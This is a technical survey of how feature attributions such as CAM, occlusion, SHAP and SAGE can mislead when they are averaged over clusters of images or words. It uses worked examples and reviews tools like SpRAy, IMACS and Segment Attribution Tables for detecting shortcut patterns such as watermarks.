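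The mean over all images equals the pattern's frequency times its mean when present (0.8 × 0.5 for A and 0.05 × 6 for B), so the mean alone does not determine the frequency. A value of 0.3 could also come from a pattern that adds 0.5 in 60% of the images, or 0.3 in all of them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) makes the same criticism of single importance scores, which conflate the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence. In its mortality data, some features with low overall importance were among the most important for particular people.

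With both averages, one can find the frequency by division, since 0.4 / 0.5 is 80%. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, define both for named image segments such as "eyes" or "mane". Their relative version averages only over images in which the segment appears, and their absolute version counts every other image as zero. The division fails for C, where it gives 0 / 0. Errors in the program that finds the segments also affect the result. If that program missed B in half of the images that contain it, the cluster mean would stay at 6 but the apparent frequency would drop to 2.5%. Hinns and Martens warn that rankings from the absolute version depend heavily on this step, and they print the number of images beside each segment's name.

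In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) average a concept's attribution over all images of a class and take a high value to mean that the concept "consistently contributes" across many examples. This does not follow, because pattern B gets three quarters of A's score from one sixteenth as many images. They also calculate how often each concept occurs, but they use this earlier, to discard rare concepts. This makes a rare concept less likely to look common, but it would also remove a pattern like B, which could be a watermark that the classifier should not be using.

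*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines a concept's prevalence by the number of images in which it is the most important concept, rather than the number in which it occurs. If A, B and C occur independently of one another, B is the most important in all 50 of its images (5% of all images), C in 285 (29%) and A in 532 (53%). This count is useful, but it depends on which other concepts are in the image. If a stronger pattern appeared in every image, A's share would drop to zero although its own contribution had not changed.

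Totals and averages can rank words differently in text classification. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) studies anchors, which are words that usually preserve the classifier's answer if they are kept while other words change. Ranking words by the number of times they were anchors favoured common words, and the top ten for one class of toy reviews included "not", "it" and "the". Ranking them by the share of their occurrences in which they were anchors favoured rare words, such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", because a word that occurs once and is an anchor that time scores 100%.

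Mor and colleagues instead compare a word's share of all anchors with its share of all non-anchors. A rare word has a tiny share of both, and "the" has a large share of the non-anchors, so neither scores well. The new list still included "not" and "it", but it dropped "the" and added "waste" and "price".

### Signed and absolute averages

Pattern C averages zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, calculate two averages for each input feature,

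$$\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i\Big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i|$$

where $n$ is here the number of examples they explain. In the left-hand formula, opposite signs cancel before the absolute value applies. The right-hand formula measures how active a feature is, whatever its direction. For A and B the two are equal, but for C they are 0 and 1.2 over the 1,000 images.

Serramazza and colleagues keep only the features that score high on both, to shrink the data before training a larger model. On synthetic data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels, their four versions kept between 2 and 19 of the informative channels and none of the uninformative ones. The versions differed in attribution method and fill value, so the range doesn't show how many informative channels the double requirement removed. Someone using this rule to explain a classifier would lose C.

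Dropping negative values creates the opposite error:

| Mean over all 1,000 images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed values | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Absolute values | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Setting negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM's final ReLU does, moves C from last place to first. C then appears to support the class, although it counts against the class as often as for it. Cai describes this ReLU as a heuristic and argues that it belongs after the sum over channels, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM put it. That placement is reasonable for displaying one map, but the average is still biased.

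Absolute values also put C first, and they hide its direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that ranking features by absolute size and ranking them by direction can give different orders. A simple example is the model $f = x_1^2 - 5 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3 and $x_2$ is −1 or 1. The contribution of $x_1$ is 4 or −4, so its mean absolute value is 4, compared with 1 for $x_2$. But a straight line fitted to the model's output has a slope of zero for $x_1$, because $x_1$ and $-x_1$ have the same effect.

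Kim and colleagues use SHAP, a method that estimates the Shapley values for a single prediction. The usual summary is the mean absolute SHAP value. If contributions are measured against the average prediction, and a pattern adds $s$ to the output in a share $p$ of the images, with an effect that does not depend on other patterns, its SHAP value is $s(1-p)$ where it is present and $-sp$ where it is absent. The signed values average zero over all images, and the absolute values average $2sp(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for A and 0.57 for B. A pattern in every image would get zero, however much it added to the output.

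The sign of an attribution can be partly arbitrary, because shifting all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that adding the same amount to one channel's weight for every class shifts the logits this way but changes the CAM wherever the channel is active. Suppose one channel responds only to B and averages 1 over the grid in B's images. Lowering its weight by 7 for every class changes B's attribution from 6 to −1 without changing any probability. Occlusion scores measured in logits also change, but those measured in probabilities do not.

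Oh and Noh address this by training a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and computing the maps from that layer. The maps then explain the new layer instead of the one that made the prediction. A simpler correction is to subtract the average logit of all classes from the class's logit before computing the attribution, which cancels any shift shared by all classes.

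### Scaling

Standard software scales each map to its own maximum, so pattern A's attribution of 0.5 becomes 1 in an image where A is the only evidence and 0.08 in an image that also contains B. The average of such maps therefore depends on both the pattern's strength and the strength of the other evidence in each image.

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with photographs of damaged grain. They recommend dividing all maps in a set by the same number, and choose the 99th percentile of all values in the set because the maximum is sensitive to outliers.

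Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, measured how much information the usual scaling loses. They summed the values in each Grad-CAM map and correlated the totals with the class's logits over a dataset. They then repeated this using one scale for the whole dataset and keeping the negative values.

| Dataset | Each map scaled separately | Common scale, negatives kept |
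|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.999 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.754 | 0.995 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.532 | 1.000 |
| Lung CT | 0.553 | 0.980 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.678 | −0.811 |

With average pooling and one linear layer, the correlation should be near 1, because the unscaled map sums to the logit minus the bias. The digits came from an attention network with several fully connected layers, and Li and colleagues blame the negative values on Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. Without a common scale, the "dog" map of a cat could be brighter than the "dog" map of a correctly classified dog.

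Li and colleagues also object that a CAM treats channels that are often active in a class the same as channels that rarely are. Their own solution doesn't fully separate the two, because it averages each channel's contribution over the images and uses low averages to filter out channels that are "not frequently activated". A channel that adds 0.4 in 60% of the images would average 0.24 and rank below one that adds 6 in 5% of them, which would average 0.3.

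### Redundant patterns

Redundancy can make a cluster's average occlusion score far too low. Suppose 700 photographs show two wheels and 100 show one. Suppose also that covering all the wheels in a photograph lowers the "car" logit by 1, but leaving one wheel visible keeps the logit unchanged. A cluster of all the wheel segments then has 1,500 members. Covering them one at a time lowers the logit only in the 100 photographs with a single wheel, so the average occlusion score is 100 / 1,500, or about 0.07. If CAM divides the same evidence between the two wheels, its average is 800 / 1,500, or about 0.53.

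The size of the cluster is misleading here as well. It counts 1,500 segments, but only 800 images contain a wheel.

### Mixed and split clusters

If a cluster contains 80 wheels with an attribution of 1 each and 20 watermarks with an attribution of 6 each, its mean attribution is 2, which matches neither pattern. Counting every member of the cluster as a wheel would also overstate the number of wheels by a quarter. Elisha and colleagues make a related objection to ACE, an earlier method that groups image segments by similarity. They argue that its reliance on generic segments can conflate features.

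An algorithm can also divide one pattern between two clusters. Each cluster's average attribution is then about right, but neither cluster's size gives the pattern's frequency. An image that shows the pattern twice may be in both clusters, so adding their sizes can count that image twice.

### Patterns that move

Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel works only if the same position corresponds to the same thing in every image. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes that researchers can average maps of brain scans because they first align the scans so that each brain region is in roughly the same place. Ordinary photographs are not aligned this way.

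Hinns and Martens cite an earlier finding that about 20% of the horse images in the PASCAL VOC training set carried a watermark. Suppose a watermark adds 6 to the logit in 20% of the images and is equally likely to be in any of the four corners. Each corner of the average map then shows 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. Pattern A, if it were always in the centre, would show 0.4 there and look more important, although the watermark contributes 1.2 on average. Grouping the heatmaps by shape does not solve this either, since Hinns and Martens expect it to produce a separate cluster for each position.

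*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) aligned occlusion maps of faces by projecting them onto a standard face model before averaging. On a public set of face photographs, covering the areas marked by these averages reduced the classifiers' confidence more than covering the areas marked by unaligned averages. Aligning the photographs by a few facial landmarks also worked less well than using the face model.

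The average map for a gender classifier highlighted the corners of the eyes, which led the researchers to suspect that the classifier was using make-up. They then ran it on a few pictures of people with and without make-up, and its confidence in "male" fell whenever a man wore make-up. The average map helped them find the pattern, but they could not tell from it or from the few pictures how often the classifier relied on make-up.

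### Agreement on a wrong answer

| Cause | Effect on CAM | Effect on occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the size of the cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite signs cancelling | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed or split clusters | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging by pixel when the pattern moves | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling each map to its own maximum | Yes, in standard software | Only if the user scales the maps |
| Dropping negative values | In Grad-CAM and most variants | Only if the user drops them |
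| Redundant patterns | Little | Yes, scores too low |
| Arbitrary shift in a channel's weights | Yes | With logits, but not with probabilities |

Comparing CAM with occlusion can reveal a cause that affects only one of them, such as redundancy, but not a cause that affects both. In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, removing cells from the last grid gives exactly the CAM scores, so both measures would give cluster means of 0.5, 6 and 0 for A, B and C. Both would rank B first, and their rank correlation would be 1.

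### Importance as predictive power

One alternative to averaging attributions is to ask how much worse the model would predict without a feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, develop this idea into a method called SAGE. For a set of features $S$, they define its predictive power $v(S)$ as the model's average loss when it knows none of the features minus its average loss when it knows those in $S$. When the model doesn't know a feature, they average its output over the values the feature could take. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value for $v$. With $d$ features,

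$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This averages the benefit of adding feature $i$ over all the sets it could join. If either of two wheels is enough, so that $v$ is 1 with one or both wheels and 0 with neither, each wheel gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Removing one wheel at a time would give each wheel 0.

Redundancy had a large effect in experiments by Covert and colleagues. They retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and correlated each model's performance with the sum of its features' importance scores. For breast cancer subtypes predicted from gene activity, the correlation was 0.86 for SAGE and −0.04 for scores from leaving out one feature at a time. For handwritten digits, with pixels as features, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.45. They explain that leaving out a single feature hardly affects a retrained model.

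SAGE accounts for redundancy but does not give a pattern's frequency. Covert and colleagues prove that a SAGE value is the average, over all examples, of the feature's Shapley value for the reduction in loss. A pattern that reduces the loss by 2 in 5% of the images therefore gets the same score, 0.1, as one that reduces it by 0.2 in half of them.

The exact definition can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature correlates with one the model uses. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the missing values independently of the known ones, which brings the scores closer to what the model does. SAGE also needs features that mean the same thing in every example. For photographs, someone would first have to define the patterns and find them in each image, and any errors would carry over into the scores.

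### Counting instead of averaging

The simplest remedy is to report several numbers for each pattern: how many images contain it, the mean and standard deviation of its attribution when present, and how often that attribution is positive or negative. For C these would be 600 images, a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2, and 300 images of each sign. The standard deviation across the whole cluster also distinguishes a pattern that adds 0.5 in every image from one that adds 5 in a tenth of the images and nothing in the rest. Both have a cluster mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.5.

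A confidence interval for the mean cannot replace the standard deviation. With 600 images, the standard error of C's mean is about 0.08, so the interval is narrow. It is centred on zero, although C's attribution is not close to zero in any image. A confidence interval is useful for small clusters, where one unusual image can change the mean.

Measuring how often the model relies on a pattern requires covering every copy of it in each image that contains it and counting how often the predicted class changes. Suppose the class leads its nearest rival by 1 in all 1,000 images, and removing a pattern changes only the class's own logit. Removing A never changes the prediction, removing B changes it in 5% of the images, and removing C changes it in 30%. This order differs from all of those in the first table. If the lead were 3, only removing B would change any predictions. Because the count depends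 on how confident the model is, the change in the logit should be reported with it.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used a count of this kind on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. When they hid the people in photographs that show both a tennis racket and a person, the model's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. That rate applies only to photographs with both. If people appeared in 90% of the racket photographs, the model would rely on them in about 57% of all racket photographs.

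The test also found patterns that count against an object, such as a cat making the model less likely to predict a tie. In one photograph, the model appeared from the saliency map not to be using the person to predict a tennis racket. But it failed to predict the racket when the person was hidden, and it still predicted one when only the racket was hidden.

The test needs an outline of every object, and the grey box that hides the person can affect the model's answer. Plumb and colleagues therefore also compared untouched photographs. The model found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in those without. This comparison avoids the grey box, but photographs without people may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket.

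The watermark experiment by Hinns and Martens shows that the strength of a feature's attribution can be a poor guide to how much a trained network relies on it. They trained several networks to tell horses from zebras, each with a watermark on a different share of the zebra photographs, and calculated all the attributions on the same watermarked test images. The watermark's average rank among the image segments, where 1 is the most important, was about 2.3 for the network trained with 25% of the zebras marked and reached 1.5 at higher shares. Over the same range, the gap in accuracy between the watermarked and the clean test images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. Half of the test images were zebras, so removing the watermark changed the answer for roughly 7% of the zebras at the 25% share and for all of them at the top of the range.

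## Tools that summarise attributions over clusters of images

The watermark that Hinns and Martens stamped onto zebra photographs imitates the one on some of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that one classifier relied mainly on the original mark, a source tag in a corner of the picture, instead of the horse. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer.

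Researchers first saw the tag in individual heatmaps. Reading every heatmap in a dataset takes too long, so they wrote a program that groups heatmaps by similarity. Later tools group image segments, concepts, photographs or activations instead. How much a user can learn about a pattern's frequency depends on what the tool groups, what it averages and whether it shows counts.

### Whole heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well, a neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, whose pixel scores add up to the class score. For the same photograph, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked mainly the corner with the tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision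 but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Their program, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and applies spectral clustering. This method derives a matrix from the similarities between heatmaps, and a large gap between two successive eigenvalues of the matrix suggests how many well-separated groups there are. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups:

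- heatmaps that mark a horse and rider
- heatmaps that mark the tag in upright photographs
- heatmaps that mark hurdles and other riding surroundings
- heatmaps that mark the tag in landscape-format photographs

SpRAy does not average attributions, so a few very strong ones cannot make a rare pattern look typical. The size of a cluster is the number of images with similar heatmaps, which is closer to how often the classifier relies on a feature than an average attribution is. But the tag is split between two clusters here, because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position and the tag's position depends on the format of the photograph. A user has to recognise that both clusters show the same tag and add their sizes.

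The sum can still be too low because each image belongs to only one cluster. Suppose 20 of 100 horse photographs carry the tag, and in 5 of them the classifier uses the tag but gives the hurdles more weight. Those 5 probably join the hurdle cluster, leaving 15 images in the two tag clusters.

SpRAy also found a pattern that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so they had padded the others at the borders. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirms the finding. Padding is an easy case for SpRAy, though, because it is always at the border.

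### Image squares from two models

Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, cluster pieces of images to compare two models. Their program works as follows:

1. For each model, it samples 100 images, with equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.
2. It cuts each image into a 4 × 4 grid and keeps the five squares with the highest gradient-based attribution.
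3. It estimates the Shapley values of these squares by blurring them and recording how the prediction changes.
4. It pools the squares from both models, passes them through a third network trained on ImageNet, and clusters that network's activations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

The selection in step 2 saves computation, because there are 32 ways to choose which of five squares to blur and 65,536 ways to choose which of sixteen. IMACS selects squares with gradients and scores them by removal, so a square that the gradient-based step does not select never gets a removal score.

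Schoop and colleagues define a cluster's importance as its average attribution, which they plot separately for each model. They plot the number of squares in the cluster and a histogram of the squares' scores beside it. The histogram can reveal a mixed cluster, since two patterns of different strength may produce two peaks. They suggest that a cluster with many squares may represent a pattern that persists across the dataset, but the way IMACS chooses squares makes cluster size an unreliable sign of this.

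The balanced sample overstates how often patterns associated with errors occur. If a test set of 10,000 images contains 100 false positives, all showing a leaf that appears nowhere else, the leaf occurs in 1% of the test set but in 25 of the 100 sampled images. Weighting each sampled image by the size of its group would correct this, but not the undercount caused by the five-square limit. If a pattern occurs in 60 sampled images but ranks among the top five squares in only 20, the other 40 are not counted. The 20 counted images are probably those in which the pattern had the strongest effect, which would make its average effect too high as well.

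To test IMACS, Schoop and colleagues trained two models on 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flower. For one model, they added a watermark at random positions to half of the sunflower training pictures. On a test set with the watermark on half of the images of every class, this model was 79.6% accurate and the ordinary model 95.1%. One of the three clusters IMACS produced consisted almost entirely of watermarks. This cluster's average attribution was near zero for the ordinary model but the highest of the three for the watermark model.

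The averages thus identified the right pattern. The watermark also appeared in a second cluster, together with parts of sunflowers, so the number of squares in the watermark cluster undercounts even the watermarks that were selected. Half of the test images carried the watermark, so Schoop and colleagues could have compared the counts with a known frequency, but they used the experiment to examine the attributions.

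They also compared a trained model with an untrained one. The untrained model's average attributions were nearly zero in every cluster, but the clusters still contained similar-looking squares because the third network does the grouping. A large cluster is therefore not evidence that a model uses the pattern.

The last test used satellite images without added patterns. A model trained on European land-use images was 93.3% accurate on its own test set and 38.7% accurate on American images. For the class "residential", IMACS showed that this model gave high attributions to greenery, and almost all the squares in the greenery group came from false positives. A model trained on the American images used a wider range of features, such as angled rooflines and residential streets. The European model's reliance on greenery is a plausible explanation for its errors, but the balanced sample contains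 a much higher ratio of false positives to true positives than normal, so it doesn't show how often the model makes this mistake.

### Segments with names

Hinns and Martens propose Segment Attribution Tables, which group segments by name instead of clustering them and average the saliency of each named segment. The tables accept any kind of heatmap, including LIME and SHAP. They also list the number of images in which each named segment was detected, so users can distinguish how often a pattern occurs from how important it is.

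Naming image parts solves the problem of patterns that appear in different positions, because a watermark has the same name in every corner. But someone has to supply the names. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve typical parts of each class and then edited the lists. For their watermark experiment, they replaced the least influential name, "neck", with "watermark". The table could therefore confirm a suspicion about the watermark but would not have prompted one, whereas SpRAy found the blue padding without such a hint.

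The average is also per pixel, which favours small segments. In the watermark experiment, the watermark averaged 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. If the watermark covered 1,000 pixels and the mane 5,000, the mane would have contributed more in total, 25.5 compared with 13.5. The tables also store each segment's size and total attribution, so a user can check for this.

The watermark became clearly visible in the tables once 15% of the zebra training pictures carried it, or 7.5% of all training pictures. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until after 25%, so the tables can reveal a shortcut before it causes many errors. They cannot show how common the watermark was in training, because the tables for every network use the same test images and therefore show the same count beside the name.

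Hinns and Martens then looked at backgrounds, using photographs of six actions. In the training pictures, each action almost always has the same setting, such as a rock wall for climbing or water for fishing, while the test pictures show other settings. They trained one network on these training pictures and a second on a mixture that included some of the test pictures. They tabulated the influence of each segment for three actions in both networks, and the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six tables. For all three actions, the person was more important in the second network than in the first, and rock, water and sea were generally less important. The second network's training also added random cropping and flipping, so the more varied backgrounds may not account for the whole change.

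Hinns and Martens found that six saliency methods ranked the parts of chihuahuas similarly, but they call this agreement potentially misleading because their absolute ranking favours parts that the segmentation model finds often, whichever saliency method they use.

An earlier tool by the same two researchers, the counterfactual frequency table, counts how often editing a named segment changes the prediction. This is much closer to measuring how often the classifier relies on that segment. The researchers say that the tool takes a lot of computation, that for some images no edit changes the prediction, and that edits such as blurring work poorly on large modern models.

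### Prevalence and reliability

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, split a concept's importance for a class into two numbers. They start from the activations $A$ of many images of the class at the layer just before the final linear layer, and approximate them as

$$A \approx U V^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept, a direction that recurs in the activations, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one sample. K-means clustering is the special case in which each sample has exactly one concept. Fel and colleagues prefer non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows several concepts per sample, such as lemon peel and leaves in the same picture.

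Next, they apply an attribution method, usually integrated gradients, to the amounts in $U$ and find the highest-scoring concept in each image. A concept's prevalence is the number of images in which it scores highest, the same definition as in *Sparks of Explainability*. Its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images.

For the class "lemon", peel texture ranked first in 90% of the samples. Another concept, a pile of round yellow objects, had a reliability of only 40%. An average attribution would not have shown these two results separately. The 40% is accuracy on the images where this concept ranked first, not the concept's effect on accuracy. Piled fruit may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as the small size of each lemon. The figure also comes from few images, because all concepts other than peel share the remaining 10% of the samples.

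Neither number measures the size of an effect, so a concept that comes first by 0.01 counts as much as one that comes first by 5. Fel and colleagues also plot the images so that those with similar importance scores lie close together, and use the plot to explain errors. For example, the classifier mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

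Their theorems come closest to a comparison of gradient-based and occlusion-based scores for whole concepts. Let $u_i$ be the amount of concept $i$ in an image, $v_i$ its direction and $w$ the final layer's weights for the class. The logit of the reconstructed activations is

$$y = b + \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$$

As with the cells of the last grid, the concepts' effects on the logit add up, so removing concept $i$ lowers the logit by $u_i (v_i \cdot w)$. This is also the logit's slope with respect to the concept, $v_i \cdot w$, times the concept's amount, $u_i$. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible results at this layer on three tests that remove or add concepts.

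Two earlier concept methods, ACE and ICE, use the plain gradient, which has no such guarantee. The gradient does not account for the amount of each concept, just as it did not account for the size of each investment in the example by Ancona and colleagues.

The equality applies to the reconstruction, which is only approximate. For a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.57 with non-negative factorisation and 0.66 with k-means. Both kinds of score therefore omit the same part of the original logit, which no concept accounts for.

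### Attribution beside cluster size

Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking “Baby”*, compared attribution with frequency in the training data. They divided the test images of each class into five clusters by their pooled activations. They then put images from two clusters into a 2 × 2 mosaic, computed a Grad-CAM map for the class, and measured the share of the map's total that fell on each cluster's images. They averaged this share over 25 mosaics for each pair of clusters. One cluster dominates the other if its share is usually above one half. They also assigned the training images to the same clusters and counted the images in each.

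On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the least dominant clusters, those with the weakest attribution, consistently had few training images, but the most dominant clusters were not reliably the largest.

Even the first half of this result has more than one possible explanation. Santos and colleagues interpret it as an effect of rarity in training. Among the baby pictures, clusters showing the baby from the front were stronger than side views, and side views were stronger than pictures of a baby further away in bed. A distant baby fills fewer cells of the last grid, so its Grad-CAM total could be lower however many such pictures the training set contained. Varying the number of training images while keeping the pictures otherwise the same would separate the two explanations, but Santos and colleagues did not do this.

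In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) cluster the activations in several layers, rather than attributions, and record each image as the sequence of clusters it passes through. In one test they gave most cat pictures a red patch and most dog pictures a blue one. Randomising the colours cut the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%. Of 10,000 images, 4,578 followed one path, and 4,576 of these had a blue patch. Of the 4,572 that followed a second path, 4,567 had a red patch. A third path held 847 images with patches of mixed colours.

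These counts directly measure how often the network's activations fall into each group. They do not by themselves prove that the network relies on a group, since a network can represent something that its final layer ignores. The fall in accuracy shows that this network used the patches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also tested how well the path alone predicts a network's answer. On a task with five hair colours, a separate model given only the path matched the network's answer 81% of the time with five clusters in the last layer, and about 90% with fifteen.

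The method's results are harder to interpret on larger networks. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the images followed 28,712 different paths, and the 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. A pattern could easily be spread over hundreds of paths, so the number of images on any one path would not show how common the pattern is.

### Six tools and a missing comparison

| Tool | What it groups | Attribution | What it averages | Frequency shown separately |
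|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Heatmaps | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Nothing | Cluster size |
| IMACS | Image squares | Shapley values, after gradient-based selection | Attribution per cluster and model | Only the number of selected squares |
| Segment Attribution Tables | Segments with the same name | Any heatmap | Saliency per pixel, then over images | Number of images with the segment |
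| Concept method of Fel and colleagues | Samples with the same top concept | Integrated gradients | Accuracy per group | Prevalence |
| Mosaic method of Santos and colleagues | Images of one class | Grad-CAM | Share of the mosaic's map | Cluster size in the training data |
| Cluster paths | Activations | None | Nothing | Number of images per path |

None of these tools compares cluster scores from CAM with cluster scores from occlusion. The theorems of Fel and colleagues cover only removals at the last layer, where the algebra already guarantees agreement. IMACS computes a gradient-based and a removal-based score for the same squares, but Schoop and colleagues use the gradient-based one only to select squares. Users therefore cannot tell whether a cluster would keep its rank if its score came from covering the same regions in the image instead of from CAM.

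### Pasting a highlighted area onto other images

A strong attribution in one photograph also need not mean that the highlighted area represents the class. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, looked for small sets of pixels that make a classifier predict a given class wherever they appear. They took one image as a canvas $x_c$ and optimised a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that blends the canvas into images $x_n$ of other classes:

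$$\tilde{x} = m \cdot x_c + (1-m)\cdot x_n$$

The optimisation raises the probability of the canvas's class for the blended images and keeps the mask small. Only the pixels with the highest mask values are then pasted onto other images. A pattern's predictive power is the share of those images that the classifier assigns to the target class, divided by the classifier's normal accuracy on that class.

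For a ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet classes, patterns covering 5% of the image had an average predictive power of 0.70, and those covering 10% reached 0.94. The score can exceed 1 because it is divided by the rate at which the classifier normally recognises the class. For "chain" it was 2.65, because the classifier normally recognised only 26% of chains but labelled 69% of the other images as chains when the pattern was added.

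Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with Grad-CAM. For each class, they took one confidently classified image, cut out the 10% that Grad-CAM marked most strongly, and pasted it onto the other images. The pasted regions had low predictive power on average. They conclude that maps of single images may poorly represent what a network has learned about a whole class.

They concede that the comparison is not quite fair, and there are good reasons to agree. They optimised their own patterns for this very test, while Grad-CAM describes one image. A pasted area may also add 4 to the target's logit without changing the prediction, if the image's own class leads by 8. And although Grad-CAM is exact for the cells of a ResNet-50, apart from negative values, those cells also depend on pixels outside the highlighted area, which are lost when the area is cut out. The result is therefore weak evidence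 against Grad-CAM as a description of one prediction, but better evidence against treating a highlighted area as a pattern that the network responds to throughout the class.

### Noise that adds up

Mor and colleagues studied text, but their explanation for the misleading word lists also applies to images. The search for anchors changes the other words at random, so it sometimes marks an irrelevant word by chance, and these errors add up for very common words. Suppose "the" occurs 5,000 times in a class and is an anchor in 2% of cases, while "broke" occurs 100 times and is an anchor in 80%. A ranking by totals then puts "the" first, with 100 anchors to 80 for "broke". Summing the absolute values of noisy heatmaps over thousands of photographs could rank background regions such as sky too high in the same way.

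When Mor and colleagues compare a word's share of the anchors with its share of the non-anchors, they assume that only a share $\alpha$ of anchors are genuine. With $A^+$ for the number of times a word is an anchor and $A^-$ for the number of times it is not, the score is

$$q = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+}{\sum A^+} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\frac{A^-}{\sum A^-}$$

where the sums run over all words. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If the class has 2,000 anchors and 100,000 non-anchors in total, "broke" scores 0.080 and "the" scores 0.051, so the order reverses. A word that occurs once, as an anchor, scores 0.001. In tweets about the coronavirus with a positive tone, "corona" fell from 15th place in the ranking by totals to below 750th.

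To evaluate the rankings, Mor and colleagues deleted each ranking's top 20 words from the documents and measured how far the class probability fell. The ranking by average did worst. The ranking by totals did about as well as the corrected one, even though it included irrelevant common words. Deleting a list of words can lower the probability a great deal even if only some of them matter, so this test is a poor way to find the irrelevant ones.

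They also added words, much as Zhao and colleagues pasted pixels. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to all toy reviews of the opposite class lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%. The drop was 8% when the sentence used "usual" instead of "small".
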